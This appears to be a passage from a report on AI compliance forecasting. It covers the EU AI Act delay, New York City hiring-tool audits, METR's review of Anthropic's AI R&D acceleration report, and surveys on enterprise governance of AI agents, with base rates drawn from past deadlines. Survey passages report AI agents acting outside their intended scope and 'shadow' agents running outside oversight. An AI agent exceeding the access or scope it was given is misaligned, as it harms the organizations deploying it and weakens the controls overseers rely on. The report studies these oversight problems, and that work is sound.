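Standards were only part of the reason for the delay. Politicians also presented it as a way to reduce burdens and protect European competitiveness. The legal scholar Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that it does little for either aim. Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU has only given itself more time. If Raposo is right, companies will face much the same work in December 2027, though they will at least have the standards if these arrive well before then.

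Other parts of the Act went ahead. The EU's AI Office gained its full enforcement powers in August 2026. Providers have had to mark AI-generated content since December 2, 2026, after a shorter delay. A new ban on AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent took effect the same day, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. Both rules are too recent for anyone to have measured compliance.

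### Scoring a forecast after the date has moved

Suppose half of all companies forecast in 2025 that their high-risk systems would comply by August 2026. If 15% of all companies were ready on that date and 45% are ready in December 2027, the realization ratio is 0.30 at the original date and 0.90 at the new one.

The original date is the fairer test because companies had that date in mind. The new date gives them 16 extra months that they had not counted on. But 0.30 would be a little harsh, because once the Commission had proposed a delay, companies had good reason to slow down and wait for the standards, and some would have missed the old date on purpose. The low figures from spring 2026 may partly reflect this.

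Waiting was still risky, because a company that needed a year to prepare had to decide by August 2025, before the delay was even proposed, and the delay became law only in the last week before the deadline. Companies that did nothing escaped the consequences, which will probably make some of them less worried about the next deadline.

Leaving postponed deadlines out of the reference class would bias it. Lawmakers are more likely to move a date when many organizations are unready, so the deadlines that hold tend to be those for which preparation was going well. It would also exclude the suspended assessments of US defence suppliers. A postponed rule can still take effect smoothly, as the switch to new medical codes did after two postponements. But anyone who forecasts compliance with an AI law by a given date has to estimate how likely the law is to apply by then and how likely the organization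 is to be ready if it does.

### New York City's law on hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that scores, ranks or classifies job applicants and employees up for promotion. The city enacted the law in 2021 and it took effect on January 1, 2023, but after delays, enforcement began only on July 5 of that year, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the agency in charge. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), an employer must have an independent auditor test the tool each year for bias by sex, race and ethnicity. The employer must also post a summary of the results on a website and tell applicants that it uses the tool.

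For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students at Cornell University looked for these documents as job seekers would, a few months after enforcement began. They searched for up to 30 minutes per employer. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice. Among the 267 with open jobs in New York City, where the duties mattered most, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

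The law applies only to employers that use a covered tool, and nobody knows how many do, so the roughly 95% of employers that posted no audit weren't necessarily breaking it. If only covered employers post audits, the compliance rate is the share of all employers that posted one (5.2% of those with jobs in the city) divided by the share that is covered. About half of covered employers complied if 10% of employers use a covered tool, and about one in ten did if 50% use one. The researchers could count the employers that complied but not those that didn't. The study's term for this is "null compliance".

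An employer without a visible audit or notice might not use such a tool. It might have sent its notices by e-mail or post, which the law allows, or put its audit on a page the students never found. Other employers may not have known about the law or may have been waiting for an auditor. Some may have kept a completed audit private, or decided that the law did not cover their software.

The last possibility matters because the definition gives employers so much discretion. A tool counts only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers with identical software can have different duties, depending on how each describes its recruiters' use of the score. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another used such tools elsewhere but had stopped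 using them for jobs in New York City to comply. One employer posted an audit with a disclaimer that its tool was not covered.

A compliance rate can be estimated for a smaller group, the twenty employers that had posted an audit, a notice or both. Their postings suggest that most of them accepted that the law covered them. Eleven of the twenty (55%) had posted both. The true rate was probably higher, since a few had no openings in the city to attach a notice to and others may have sent theirs privately. The figure can't stand for all covered employers, because these twenty had made some effort.

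The audits that employers did publish look suspiciously good. They report impact ratios, meaning the rate at which a tool selects people from one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. In US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign of discrimination, and only nine of the 386 published ratios were that low. Yet in a companion study, people who work in the audit industry said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below 0.8. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then did not post it.

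Local Law 144 does not forbid a low ratio, but publishing one could help someone sue the employer for discrimination. The fine for not publishing is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and a lawsuit can cost much more. The employers with the worst results therefore have the strongest reason not to publish. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) has since found more audits, with 116 published by early November 2024, but a larger collection has the same bias if employers hold back the bad ones.

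### When the inspector misses the problems

A regulator with access to employers' records could answer questions that outside researchers can't. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how well the city's agency had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. According to DLA Piper's summary, the agency had examined the audits posted by 32 companies and found one problem, while the state auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems.

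If each of the 17 possible violations concerned a different company, more than half of the companies had a problem and the agency had passed nearly all of them. Some of the 17 may turn out not to be violations, but a difference this large means that verified readiness also depends on who verifies it. The agency had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

The agency also relied on complaints to find violations. *Null Compliance* reported that, as far as its researchers knew, nobody had complained by the time of publication. The lack of complaints is weak evidence that employers were complying, because 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the agency, and applicants can't complain about software they don't know about. According to a press release from the comptroller, reprinted by the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025),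 the agency had particular trouble finding violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI.

The agency has promised to adopt most of the auditors' recommendations, including interviews with employers and demonstrations of their tools. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* also reports this promise. Demonstrations should help, because an inspector who watches a recruiter use the software can judge whether the law covers it.

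New York City also relies on its own agencies to disclose which AI tools they use, according to a City & State (2026) article about another state audit. A city spokesperson responded that the March 2026 inventory documented a record number of tools. The longer list may be progress, but it could also mean that agencies are using more AI, and it doesn't show how many tools they left off.

### Anthropic's report on its own research

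AI developers also set requirements for themselves. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a safety policy with thresholds for how much AI speeds up AI development, and it publishes risk reports that compare its models with those thresholds. In August 2026 it reported that AI had significantly sped up its research, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga covered the claim in *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

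METR, a California nonprofit that tests AI models, then checked the public report against a private version (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. It thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

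The public wording therefore understated the speed-up without being clearly false. This is very different from the defence supplier that scored itself at 104 when a consultant put it at −142. An error of a few hundredths matters when a company is close to a threshold in its own policy, though it would hardly matter in most reports. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of July 15 were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

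METR had raised an earlier objection in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covered the February 2026 risk report. It said Anthropic's argument overlooked the chance of a large speed-up in research before AI could do all of it.

METR also made its own estimate, and most of the team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) gave this as the headline finding. But according to Brinsa, METR would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3, and its main benchmark analysis gave 1.9, while other reasonable assumptions gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9.

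METR attributed roughly 80% of the increase to AI. If the total factor is 2, simply dividing the increase gives AI a factor of about 1.8, so Anthropic's "not yet" could still have been right in a narrow sense. The main problem is that the public report gave a verdict without a range or probability to show how close the company thought it was.

Anthropic's staff were a much worse source than its report. In informal polls on the company's chat system, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Their own speed differs from the pace of model development, since an experiment that takes an hour to write may still wait days for computing power. People may also be poor judges of how much AI helps them. In its earlier review, METR cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

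Outsiders had not foreseen the acceleration either. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. METR improved on these guesses because it had access to internal data, which suggests that access matters more here than independence alone.

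The public can't check METR's work in the same way. METR writes in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR kept control of its conclusions and disclosed where redactions mattered, but it acknowledged that readers still have to trust it "much more than would be ideal".

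Five days after METR published its review, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The outside review may have prompted this conclusion, or Anthropic may have reached it independently.

### The next dates

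New York State's RAISE Act, a law on large AI developers, takes effect in January 2027. The EU's postponed duties for stand-alone high-risk systems follow in December 2027, and Illinois will require independent audits of large developers from 2028. The Illinois audits could supply regular verified figures on developers, if the auditors get the kind of access METR had and can publish more of their findings. Someone would also have to ask the developers beforehand whether they expect to pass, or there will be no forecasts to compare the results with, as has been the case with the AI Act so far.

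## What companies say about their readiness to govern AI agents

Surveys about AI agents seldom ask companies to forecast their readiness either. Companies answered at least 14 surveys about governing AI or AI agents between July 2025 and September 2026, but only one of those surveys published results on whether companies thought they could pass a test of that governance by a set time. The rest mostly report how confident companies feel or how developed their controls are today. The share giving a favourable answer ranges from 11% to 94%.

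### What a company has to be able to do

A shop that uses an AI agent to handle refunds has to know that the agent exists, restrict it to the refund system, record what it does, be able to stop it quickly, and make someone responsible for its mistakes. IDC (2026), a market research firm, gives security chiefs similar advice, including "least privilege" (giving an agent only the access its task requires), approval for sensitive actions, monitoring, detailed logs, and kill switches that shut an agent down. Fierce Network's *AI governance gap widens as enterprises race to deploy agentic AI* quotes IBM as saying that an agent that isn't "registered, owned, observable and stoppable" should not go into use.

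A company first needs a list of its agents, because it can't restrict or stop an agent it doesn't know about. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026) describes a survey of 202 IT and security leaders by the research firm Enterprise Management Associates, in which 47% could not reliably list all their agents. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026) reports that 82% of organizations had discovered "shadow" agents, which run outside official oversight, in the past year.

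Some of the other abilities are easy to test. A company can time how long it takes to switch an agent off, or try to reconstruct what one agent did last month. In the EMA survey, 46% could not easily produce a complete record of one agent's activity over the past 30 days. Kiteworks' *2026 Data Security and Compliance Risk Report* (2026) found that 23% of organizations with AI in production had never tested whether they could shut their agents down. Testing whether a list of agents is complete is much harder, so a company could sincerely overrate its ability to list all its agents, which every other step depends on.

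Assigning responsibility is probably the quickest step, as naming a security officer was for hospitals under HIPAA. McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) scored about 500 organizations on a four-level scale. Those with a clear owner for responsible AI averaged 2.6, compared with 1.8 for those without one. Having an owner may have raised the scores, but companies that take governance seriously are also more likely to appoint one.

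### Dates for using agents, not for governing them

Grant Thornton's *The AI proof gap* (2026) is the one survey here that did ask about a set time. Of 950 American business leaders, 78% lacked strong confidence that they could pass an independent audit of their AI governance within 90 days. The other 22% is the closest figure to a readiness forecast in any of these surveys. The share who expected to pass could be higher, because some of the 78% may have expected to pass without being strongly confident. The wording varies here too, since Grant Thornton's press release says "full" confidence instead of "strong" confidence.

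Among companies that had fully integrated AI, 74% were strongly confident of passing an audit, according to the Journal of Accountancy. They may have better controls, or they may just be more confident about AI in general. Audits of the same companies 90 days later would have shown which explanation was right.

In surveys, companies more often admit to being behind on governing AI than promise to be ready soon. IBM (2026), working with the research firm Oxford Economics, surveyed 2,000 senior technology executives, and 77% said AI adoption was already outpacing their ability to govern it.

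The optimistic dates for when companies will be ready to govern AI agents come from firms that sell advice. KPMG's *AI at Scale* (January 2026) quoted the head of the firm's AI and data labs, who predicted that 2026 would be the year "we begin to see" systems of agents "governed end-to-end by robust control systems". That prediction is hard to get wrong, because a single well-run company would fulfil it.

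Analysts have been more pessimistic. Fierce Network reports that the research firm Gartner predicted 40% of enterprises would demote or drop some of their autonomous agents by 2027 because of governance failures. According to AvePoint's *The State of AI 2026* (2026), Gartner also expects 75% of enterprises to consider their method of monitoring agents their most important tool by 2027, up from 1%. This second forecast covers what companies will value and doesn't predict what they will be able to do.

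Companies do give dates for *using* agents. Deloitte surveyed 3,235 business and IT leaders in 24 countries and found that 74% expected their companies to use agents at least moderately by 2027. *As the Use Agentic AI Increases, Governance Frameworks Stagnate* (Slack-Jorgensen, 2026) reports that 23% already did at the time of the survey. Only 21% had a mature model for governing agents, so at least 53% expected to reach that level of use by 2027 but did not yet have such a model. The published results don't show whether these companies expect to build one in time or manage without one.

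Companies' forecasts of their AI use can at least be checked against what later happened. GRC Report's *Deloitte Survey Shows AI Adoption Racing Ahead of Governance Readiness* notes that 25% of Deloitte's respondents had moved at least 40% of their AI pilots into production, and that more than half expected to reach that level within three to six months. That period has passed, but Deloitte's next survey asked different questions, so its results can't be used to check the forecast.

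McKinsey did check one forecast by its survey respondents. In *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), the share who had expected AI to shrink their workforce was about double the share who reported a year later that it had, a realization ratio of about 0.5. Businesses in the US Census survey erred in the other direction in 2026, underestimating how fast their use of AI would grow. Forecasting jobs is also different from forecasting governance, so neither result is much evidence of how well companies would forecast their own controls.

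### How many call their governance mature

Deloitte's criteria for "mature" include clear limits on what agents may decide alone, real-time monitoring, and records of everything an agent did. Other surveys use different standards. Lichtenberg's Fortune article *HBR* (2025) describes a July 2025 survey by Harvard Business Review Analytic Services, which the software company Workato and Amazon Web Services sponsored. The networking and security equipment company Cisco (2025) surveyed 8,000 leaders, and the trade publication Pipeline reports the result on agents. Deloitte's *AI Agents are Only the Beginning* (2026) covers a second survey, limited to American organizations that were at least piloting agents.

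| Source | Respondents | What they said about their organization | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 2,000 technology executives | Completely prepared for the number of agents expected in the next year | 11% |
| Lichtenberg | 603 business and technology leaders | Risk and governance controls fully in place | 12% |
| Deloitte, 24 countries | 3,235 business and IT leaders | Mature governance model for agents | 21% |
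| McKinsey | About 500 organizations | Level 3 or higher out of 4 on governing agents | About 30% |
| Pipeline, on Cisco | 8,000 IT and business leaders | Fully equipped to control and secure agents | 31% |
| Deloitte, United States | 501 managers and executives | "Prepared" or "highly prepared" in risk, security and governance | 39% |

The answers differ less than the forecasts before the GDPR did, and wording probably explains much of the difference. To count as ready, IBM's respondents had to be "completely" prepared, while Deloitte's American respondents only had to be "prepared". IBM also asked about next year's agents. Its respondents expected to have 38% more agents by 2027, an average of 1,661 per company according to Fierce Network. A company could be coping with its current agents and still doubt that it could handle that many.

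Even the 39% figure for preparedness in risk, security and governance seems too high. In the same American survey, 70% of leaders did not feel that they could trust and govern agents, so at least 9% must have called their organization prepared despite lacking that confidence.

Nobody outside the companies checked any of these answers. The closest thing to an outside check comes from the Thomson Reuters Foundation's AI Company Data Initiative, which studied what companies disclose. Fierce Network reports that 87% of the companies in the study had not publicly committed to any named framework for governing AI, and only 12.4% had a policy to ensure that a human oversees AI systems. A company can have good controls without disclosing them, so governance could be better than these figures suggest. But the study also found that companies mentioned policies and committees more often than they gave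 evidence of working controls, and a company that had such controls would have little reason to leave them out.

### Confidence and what lies behind it

Respondents give far more favourable answers when asked about confidence instead of maturity. In the EMA survey, 94% were confident that their agents had no more access than they needed. But when EMA asked how agents get their access, only 32.7% said that each agent received least-privilege access for its task.

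The same people answered both questions, so at least 61% of them were confident without having done the work that would justify it. The 33% may be too high, because it is also self-reported.

The size of the gap depends on which answers are compared, though. The 94% combines the 48.5% who were "very confident" with the 45.5% who were only "somewhat confident", which implies some doubt. Another figure open to interpretation is the 38.1% who gave their agents broad access but reviewed it periodically, which a reasonable manager might consider enough. There is no gap if the 48.5% who were very confident are compared with the 70.8% who used least privilege or periodic reviews.

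Cequence Security, which commissioned the survey, sells security products, so a large gap between confidence and practice is good for its business, as it was for Phoenix's in health care. A sponsor can widen the gap without falsifying anything by measuring confidence loosely and practice strictly.

A second comparison is harder to explain away. If 94% were confident about their agents' access and 47% couldn't reliably list their agents, at least 41% were confident without having a reliable list. Many of them may have been only somewhat confident, but it is unclear what even that confidence was based on. Cequence's security chief, Randolph Barr, thinks such answers usually reflect whether a company has a policy and a procedure, and that people assume following the procedure makes them secure.

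EMA's respondents were almost as sure about the future, with about 92% confident that their governance could keep pace with changes in AI agents. Yet 67.8% had seen a security or governance review delay or stop a deployment. The survey's report treats the delays as a sign that governance arrives too late. They could equally be a sign that it works, since an effective review will sometimes stop a deployment.

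The Cloud Security Alliance survey, commissioned by the security company Token Security, has a similar ambiguity. 68% of organizations were highly confident that they could see their agents, and 82% had found shadow agents, so at least half fall into both groups. Some of these were surely overconfident, but others may have been confident because they had searched for shadow agents and found them. Only 19% of organizations were highly confident that they fully retired agents they no longer used.

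In an older but more systematic survey by the consulting firm BCG, executives at 1,034 large organizations rated their overall progress on responsible AI, then answered 21 detailed questions about it. Of the 35% that said they had fully implemented a responsible AI programme, 54% were less advanced than they believed. The detailed answers therefore supported a claim of full implementation at only about 16% of all the organizations. BCG decided which answers counted as full implementation, and it sells advice on the subject. Still, the results suggest that companies were overrating their AI governance well before agents made it harder, since the survey was not about agents or any recent technology.

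### What incidents can and cannot show

Several survey reports present security incidents as proof that companies' confidence is misplaced. AvePoint, whose software helps companies control their data, and the firm Osterman Research surveyed 750 managers and executives. More than four in five were very or extremely confident that they could prevent unauthorized access to data. Yet 72% of the "very confident" and 62% of the "extremely confident" had suffered at least one AI-related incident of unauthorized access in the past year.

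In AvePoint's figures, the most confident group had fewer incidents, which is evidence against its suggestion that confidence may itself be a sign of risk. The 10-point difference is probably not due to chance, since one group had roughly 380 respondents and the other 240. AvePoint gives no figure for companies that lacked confidence. If 90% of those had incidents, confidence would be a useful sign of better protection, even though most confident companies had incidents too.

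An incident is also poor evidence about a company's governance unless one knows how many agents it runs. Suppose one company runs 1,000 agents, each with a 0.5% chance of causing an incident in a year, and another runs 10 agents, each with a 5% chance. If the incidents are independent, the first company has a 99% chance of at least one incident and the second has a 40% chance. The first company would look worse in a survey, even though each of its agents is a tenth as likely to cause an incident.

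A company that logs everything its agents do can also truthfully report more mistakes than a company without logs, because it notices ones that the other company never sees.

Definitions of an AI incident vary so much that the surveys barely seem to describe the same thing. About 8% of organizations reported AI incidents to McKinsey, 65% reported incidents with agents to the Cloud Security Alliance, and 88% reported security breaches due to agents to AvePoint. AvePoint counted poor logging that hampered an investigation as a breach. IBM counted any unintended or harmful event that a person had to correct, and found an average of 54 per organization in a year. By that definition, an agent's error that a supervisor catches and fixes counts as an incident, although catching and fixing errors is what good governance is supposed to achieve.

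The EMA survey is more informative because it separates harm from near misses. In 65% of organizations, an agent had acted outside its intended scope. Judging by SecureWorld's figures, 29% of all organizations suffered measurable harm as a result and 36% caught the problem first. (The article describes these as shares of the 65%, but they add up to exactly 65, so they are almost certainly shares of the whole sample.) More than half of the affected organizations therefore stopped the agent in time, whether through good controls or luck.

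Claims that governance prevents incidents need the same caution. According to IBM, organizations that build controls into their AI systems have 25% fewer incidents than those that govern manually, and run 16 times as many agents. If both comparisons involve the same two groups, the organizations with built-in controls have about 95% fewer incidents per agent. Built-in controls may well help, but a difference that large makes it more likely that the two groups count agents or incidents differently.

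### Executives and security chiefs

General business leaders seem more confident than the people who run security. In a KPMG survey from the third quarter of 2026, 73% of leaders were confident that they could manage AI risks at scale. Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026) asked 306 security chiefs and other senior security executives about more specific abilities. Only 47% were confident that they could identify all their agents, 46% that they could control what the agents had access to, and 45% that they could authorize what individual agents did. For each ability, fewer than 30% "strongly" agreed.

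Executives' jobs probably explain part of this difference. A security chief sees the gaps every day, while other executives hear about them in summaries. Similarly, the staff who fill in a defence supplier's self-assessment know things that the chief executive who signs it may not. Only 31% of Okta's respondents felt fully aligned with their executives and board on how much AI risk was acceptable. In EMA's survey, chief information or technology officers approved new agents in 54.5% of organizations, while security chiefs had the final say in 15.8%. The people approving agents may be under pressure to approve them, since 80% of the technology executives IBM surveyed said their chief executive was driving an AI transformation.

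But the respondent's job can't be the whole explanation. EMA's 94% also came from IT and security leaders, and IBM's 11% came from technology chiefs responsible for deploying the agents. The wording of the question seems to matter at least as much. KPMG asked about managing risk in general, so respondents could think of their policies and committees, whereas Okta named three things that a company either can or cannot do. None of the surveyors put the same question to a chief executive and a security chief at the same company, which would separate the effects of job and wording.

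In Okta's results by country, German security chiefs were the most confident about overseeing agents, yet 58% of them placed their organization in the two lowest of four stages of maturity. Only about 26 Germans took part, too few to support a firm conclusion. Across all countries, the maturity ratings were consistent with more concrete answers. Half of the organizations in the top stage said they could cut off a misbehaving agent within minutes, compared with 26% overall, while 18% of those in the bottom stage said they could not identify or stop one at all. Okta sells tools for managing agents' identities and advises readers to consider them.

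### How fast governance has improved

Repeated surveys disagree about how fast companies are improving. In Cisco's index, 13% of organizations counted as fully ready for AI in 2025, according to CXM's *Cisco’s AI Readiness Index 2025 Reports “Mind the Gap”* (2025). The Letter Two's *Most Companies Still Aren’t Ready for AI* (2025) reports that the share had not changed in a year. Companies could be improving even while the share stays flat, if being ready for AI requires more each year as the technology advances.

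McKinsey's average maturity score rose from 2.0 in 2025 to 2.3 in 2026. At that pace, the average organization would reach level 3 in a little over two years and level 4 in nearly six. The 2026 score was the first to include agent governance, which may have lowered the average because organizations scored badly on it. The respondents may also have changed. BCG (2023) warned that different people had answered its own survey in 2022 and 2023.

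Confidence has risen much faster than maturity. In KPMG's surveys, the share of leaders who were confident of managing AI risks at scale rose from 57% to 73% in a single quarter, while the share developing or using multi-agent systems rose from 6% to 25%. Companies are unlikely to have improved their controls that much while taking on so many harder systems. Sampling error may explain part of these increases. KPMG said its late 2025 survey covered 130 leaders (though some of its published tables add up to 305), and with 130 respondents, sampling error alone could move each figure by eight or nine points. Definitions were also shifting. KPMG attributed a fall in reported agent deployment from 42% to 26% in late 2025 partly to leaders becoming stricter about what they called an agent.

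AvePoint's respondents also became more confident between 2025 and 2026, with the share who felt very or extremely able to prevent unauthorized access rising from 75.5% to more than 80%. Over the same period, the share reporting a breach related to generative AI rose from 75% to almost 90%, and the share that didn't know whether employees were using unapproved AI tools nearly tripled, to 17.6%. The rise in breaches may only reflect greater use of AI, but the rise in companies that don't know about unapproved tools is a worse sign, because a company has to know which tools its employees use before it can govern them.

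Kiteworks is the only one of these firms to have published something like a forecast of agent governance and later followed it up. For its *Data Security and Compliance Risk Forecast Report* (2025), it asked 225 security and risk leaders in late 2025 which controls they had and which they planned. Kiteworks wrote, without giving a source, that companies have historically completed only 60–70% of what they plan for security. Its projections for the end of 2026 were more generous, ranging from companies completing about 70% of their plans to completing all of them. In spring 2026 it asked 459 people about the same controls.

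| Control | In place, late 2025 | Planned | Projected for the end of 2026 | In place, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kill switch | 40% | 34% | 64–74% | 30% |
| Restricting agents to authorized tasks and data | 37% | 39% | 64–76% | 26% |

Kiteworks concluded that the gap had "widened, not narrowed". If its two surveys were comparable, a quarter of the companies with kill switches would have got rid of them within about six months, which is very unlikely. The share with human review of agents' work fell even further, from 59% to 30%. Different respondents and stricter wording explain the drops better. Half of the second sample came from the EU and the UK, and the second survey counted a kill switch only if the company had a formal, documented ability to shut agents down. The second report also gives the share with kill switches as 21% in one passage and 30% in others.

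The two surveys therefore don't show whether companies are carrying out their plans. The projections run to the end of December 2026. If Kiteworks asked the same 225 respondents the same questions in January 2027, it could calculate the first proper realization ratio for AI agent governance.

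## What the cases have in common, and a base rate for agent governance claims

Nobody has yet measured a realization ratio for AI agent governance, so anyone judging a company's claim has to use one from earlier deadlines. The usual method is reference class forecasting. It has a fairly good record in public construction, but researchers have hardly tested it on anything like a readiness survey.

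### From past cases to a new forecast

A forecaster using the method chooses a class of comparable past cases and arranges their outcomes in a distribution. The forecaster then decides where the new case belongs in that distribution and adjusts the original forecast to match.

Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to project management*, illustrated this with 172 completed road projects, 80% of which had cost at most 32% more than planned. A planner who expects a motorway to cost £100 million should therefore budget £132 million to accept a 20% risk of overspending, or £115 million to accept a 50% risk. The planner doesn't have to guess what will go wrong with this motorway. Flyvbjerg would allow a smaller addition only if there is evidence that the planner estimates costs better than the earlier planners did.

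How far to adjust depends on how much the original forecast reveals. Suppose that firms expected a job to take 12 months on average and it took them 20. Another firm now expects to need only 8 months. If forecasts don't show which firms will finish sooner, the best estimate for this firm is 20 months. If forecasts and outcomes vary by about the same amount, and r is the correlation between them, then

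adjusted forecast = average outcome + r × (own forecast − average forecast)

The firm should expect to take 16 months if the correlation is perfect, and about 18 months if it is 0.45, roughly the correlation in Capgemini's country figures on the GDPR.

Kahneman once worked on a team writing a curriculum for Israeli high schools, and its members estimated that they would need 18 to 30 months. One of them, an expert on curriculum development, then tried to recall how similar teams had fared. About 40% had never finished, and the rest had all taken at least seven years. The team carried on anyway and took eight years, and the curriculum was rarely used. One person's memory is a poor dataset, but a forecast based on it would have been far more accurate than the team's. The expert's memory also covered the teams that gave up, which a list of completed projects would have left out.

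### The record in public planning

Britain has required the method for large transport projects since 2003. In an early test in 2004, reviewers applied it to a planned tram line in Edinburgh. The promoter expected the line to cost about £320 million, including an allowance for optimism. The reviewers calculated that an 80% chance of staying within budget would require £400 million.

Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, found that the average cost overrun in Britain fell from 38% to 5% after the government adopted the method. The two figures may not be fully comparable, because the first covers 50 large public projects and the second 39 transport projects. Larger budgets could also explain the whole improvement, since raising a project's budget by 31% is enough to cut a 38% overrun to 5%. That would still be a success, because the method is meant to make forecasts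 more accurate rather than to reduce costs.

Park also compared the British projects with 68 American ones whose planners had not used the method. The British planners aimed for 50% of projects to stay within budget, and 62% did. The American planners aimed for 70%, but only 53% did. With only 39 British projects, the better-than-planned result could be due to chance, but the American shortfall almost certainly isn't. Park had no data on cancelled projects, so some of the worst cases are missing in both countries.

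Other research mostly favours the method, with some clear exceptions. *Reference class forecasting*, a 2025 review by Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues at Cranfield University and Penn State, covered 61 articles. In one study of 420 public buildings in Turkey, the method made cost forecasts more accurate. Icelandic road planners had little to gain from it because their forecasts were already good, and it did not improve the estimates for a large Danish public project. A study of 57 dams found that the method would have stopped some that lost money, but also some that were worth building.

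Many of the favourable studies covered only a few projects. Cantarelli and colleagues also cite an earlier review that found no statistically validated research on the method outside engineering. Applying the method to readiness surveys is therefore an extrapolation, though the student experiments give some reason to think it will help.

### What the critics object to

The hardest step is choosing the reference class. The UK government's *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals* (2020) includes data on delays in 1,318 IT projects worldwide. The median project finished on time, but among the 36 British projects, the median took 51% longer than planned. Someone forecasting a British IT project could defend using either class, and the two would lead to very different forecasts.

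A narrower reference class contains cases that are more alike, but fewer of them. Under the British guidance, 20–30 similar projects are enough. Oxford Global Projects, the consultancy that wrote the guidance, also concludes that the method is still best practice, but it holds the database the method relies on, so its verdict isn't independent.

People can also offset the correction by anticipating it. Cantarelli and colleagues warn that planners who expect someone to raise their estimates may lower them in advance. Similarly, a software supplier that expects customers to discount its promises may promise more. An anonymous survey respondent has less reason to do this. Flyvbjerg also expects the method to help little when planners mislead on purpose, unless they face penalties for inaccurate forecasts.

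Even an accurate correction may be too large for anyone to accept. By Flyvbjerg's figures, a rail planner who wants a 90% chance of staying within budget must add 68% to the estimated cost. Cantarelli and colleagues suspect that funders would compromise on 20–30%, which may be too little to cover the overrun but enough to encourage waste. A reader who calculates that a forecast of 60% should be 5% may likewise settle on 50% because it sounds more reasonable.

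Researchers also disagree about whether bias causes most overruns, and some put more weight on complexity and honest error. For someone correcting a forecast, the cause matters less than whether it will persist. But a correction borrowed from elsewhere can make a forecast worse. In a study of Swedish road and rail projects, Chapman found a typical cost overrun of only 2.7%, so adding Flyvbjerg's 15% to a typical Swedish road budget would have made the forecast less accurate.

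### The cases side by side

| Deadline and group | Forecast ready | Ready later | Who judged the outcome | Realization ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk data, largest banks, January 2016 | 53% | 3% | Supervisors | 0.06 |
| Risk data, largest banks, end of 2018 | 87% | 0% | Supervisors | 0 |
| Risk data, largest banks, end of 2021 | 85% | 6% | Supervisors | 0.08 |
| GDPR, large companies, 14 months after forecast | 92% | 28% | The companies | 0.30 |
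| GDPR, US and European organizations | 52% | At least 39% | The organizations | At least 0.75 |
| HIPAA security, providers | 74% | 43% | The providers | 0.58 |
| HIPAA security, providers, 2012 audits | 74% | At most 20% | Federal auditors | At most 0.27 |
| HIPAA security, payers | 80% | 74% | The payers | 0.93 |
| HIPAA privacy, providers | 75% | 78% | The providers | 1.04 |
| Year 2000, critical federal systems | 100% | 99.9% | Agencies, with independent checks | 1.00 |
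| New medical codes, physician practices | Under 50% | Claims rejected at the usual rate | Medicare | None |

The table omits the best-known GDPR ratio, Capgemini's 0.36, because the underlying forecast probably includes companies that had said they were behind schedule. For the first bank forecast, the Basel Committee's *Second progress report on banks' adoption of risk data aggregation principles* counts 31 banks instead of 30, but the ratio is 0.06 either way.

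The ratio is low in every case judged by outsiders except the year 2000 repairs. Outside judging may not be the reason, because the banks also had some of the hardest work. The best comparison is between the two rows for HIPAA security among providers, but even that is rough because the rows cover different organizations seven years apart.

A routine discount would have produced a large error for the year 2000 computer problem. Multiplying the government's forecast by 0.58 would have predicted that 58% of critical systems would be ready, but almost all of them were.

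The discount would also have been wrong for the new medical codes. Fewer than half of physician practices said they would be ready, and the discount would have lowered that figure to less than 29% when it needed to be raised.

### If 60% of companies forecast readiness

Suppose that 60% of companies say they will govern their AI agents adequately within a year. The self-reported ratios for the most similar work, which is security and data protection, give these results:

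| Past case | Ratio | Companies that would later call themselves ready |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, large companies | 0.30 | 18% |
| HIPAA security, providers | 0.58 | 35% |
| HIPAA security, payers | 0.93 | 56% |

If outside assessors judged the companies as strictly as supervisors judged the banks, fewer than 5% would pass. The ratio from the HIPAA audits would put the figure at 16% at most.

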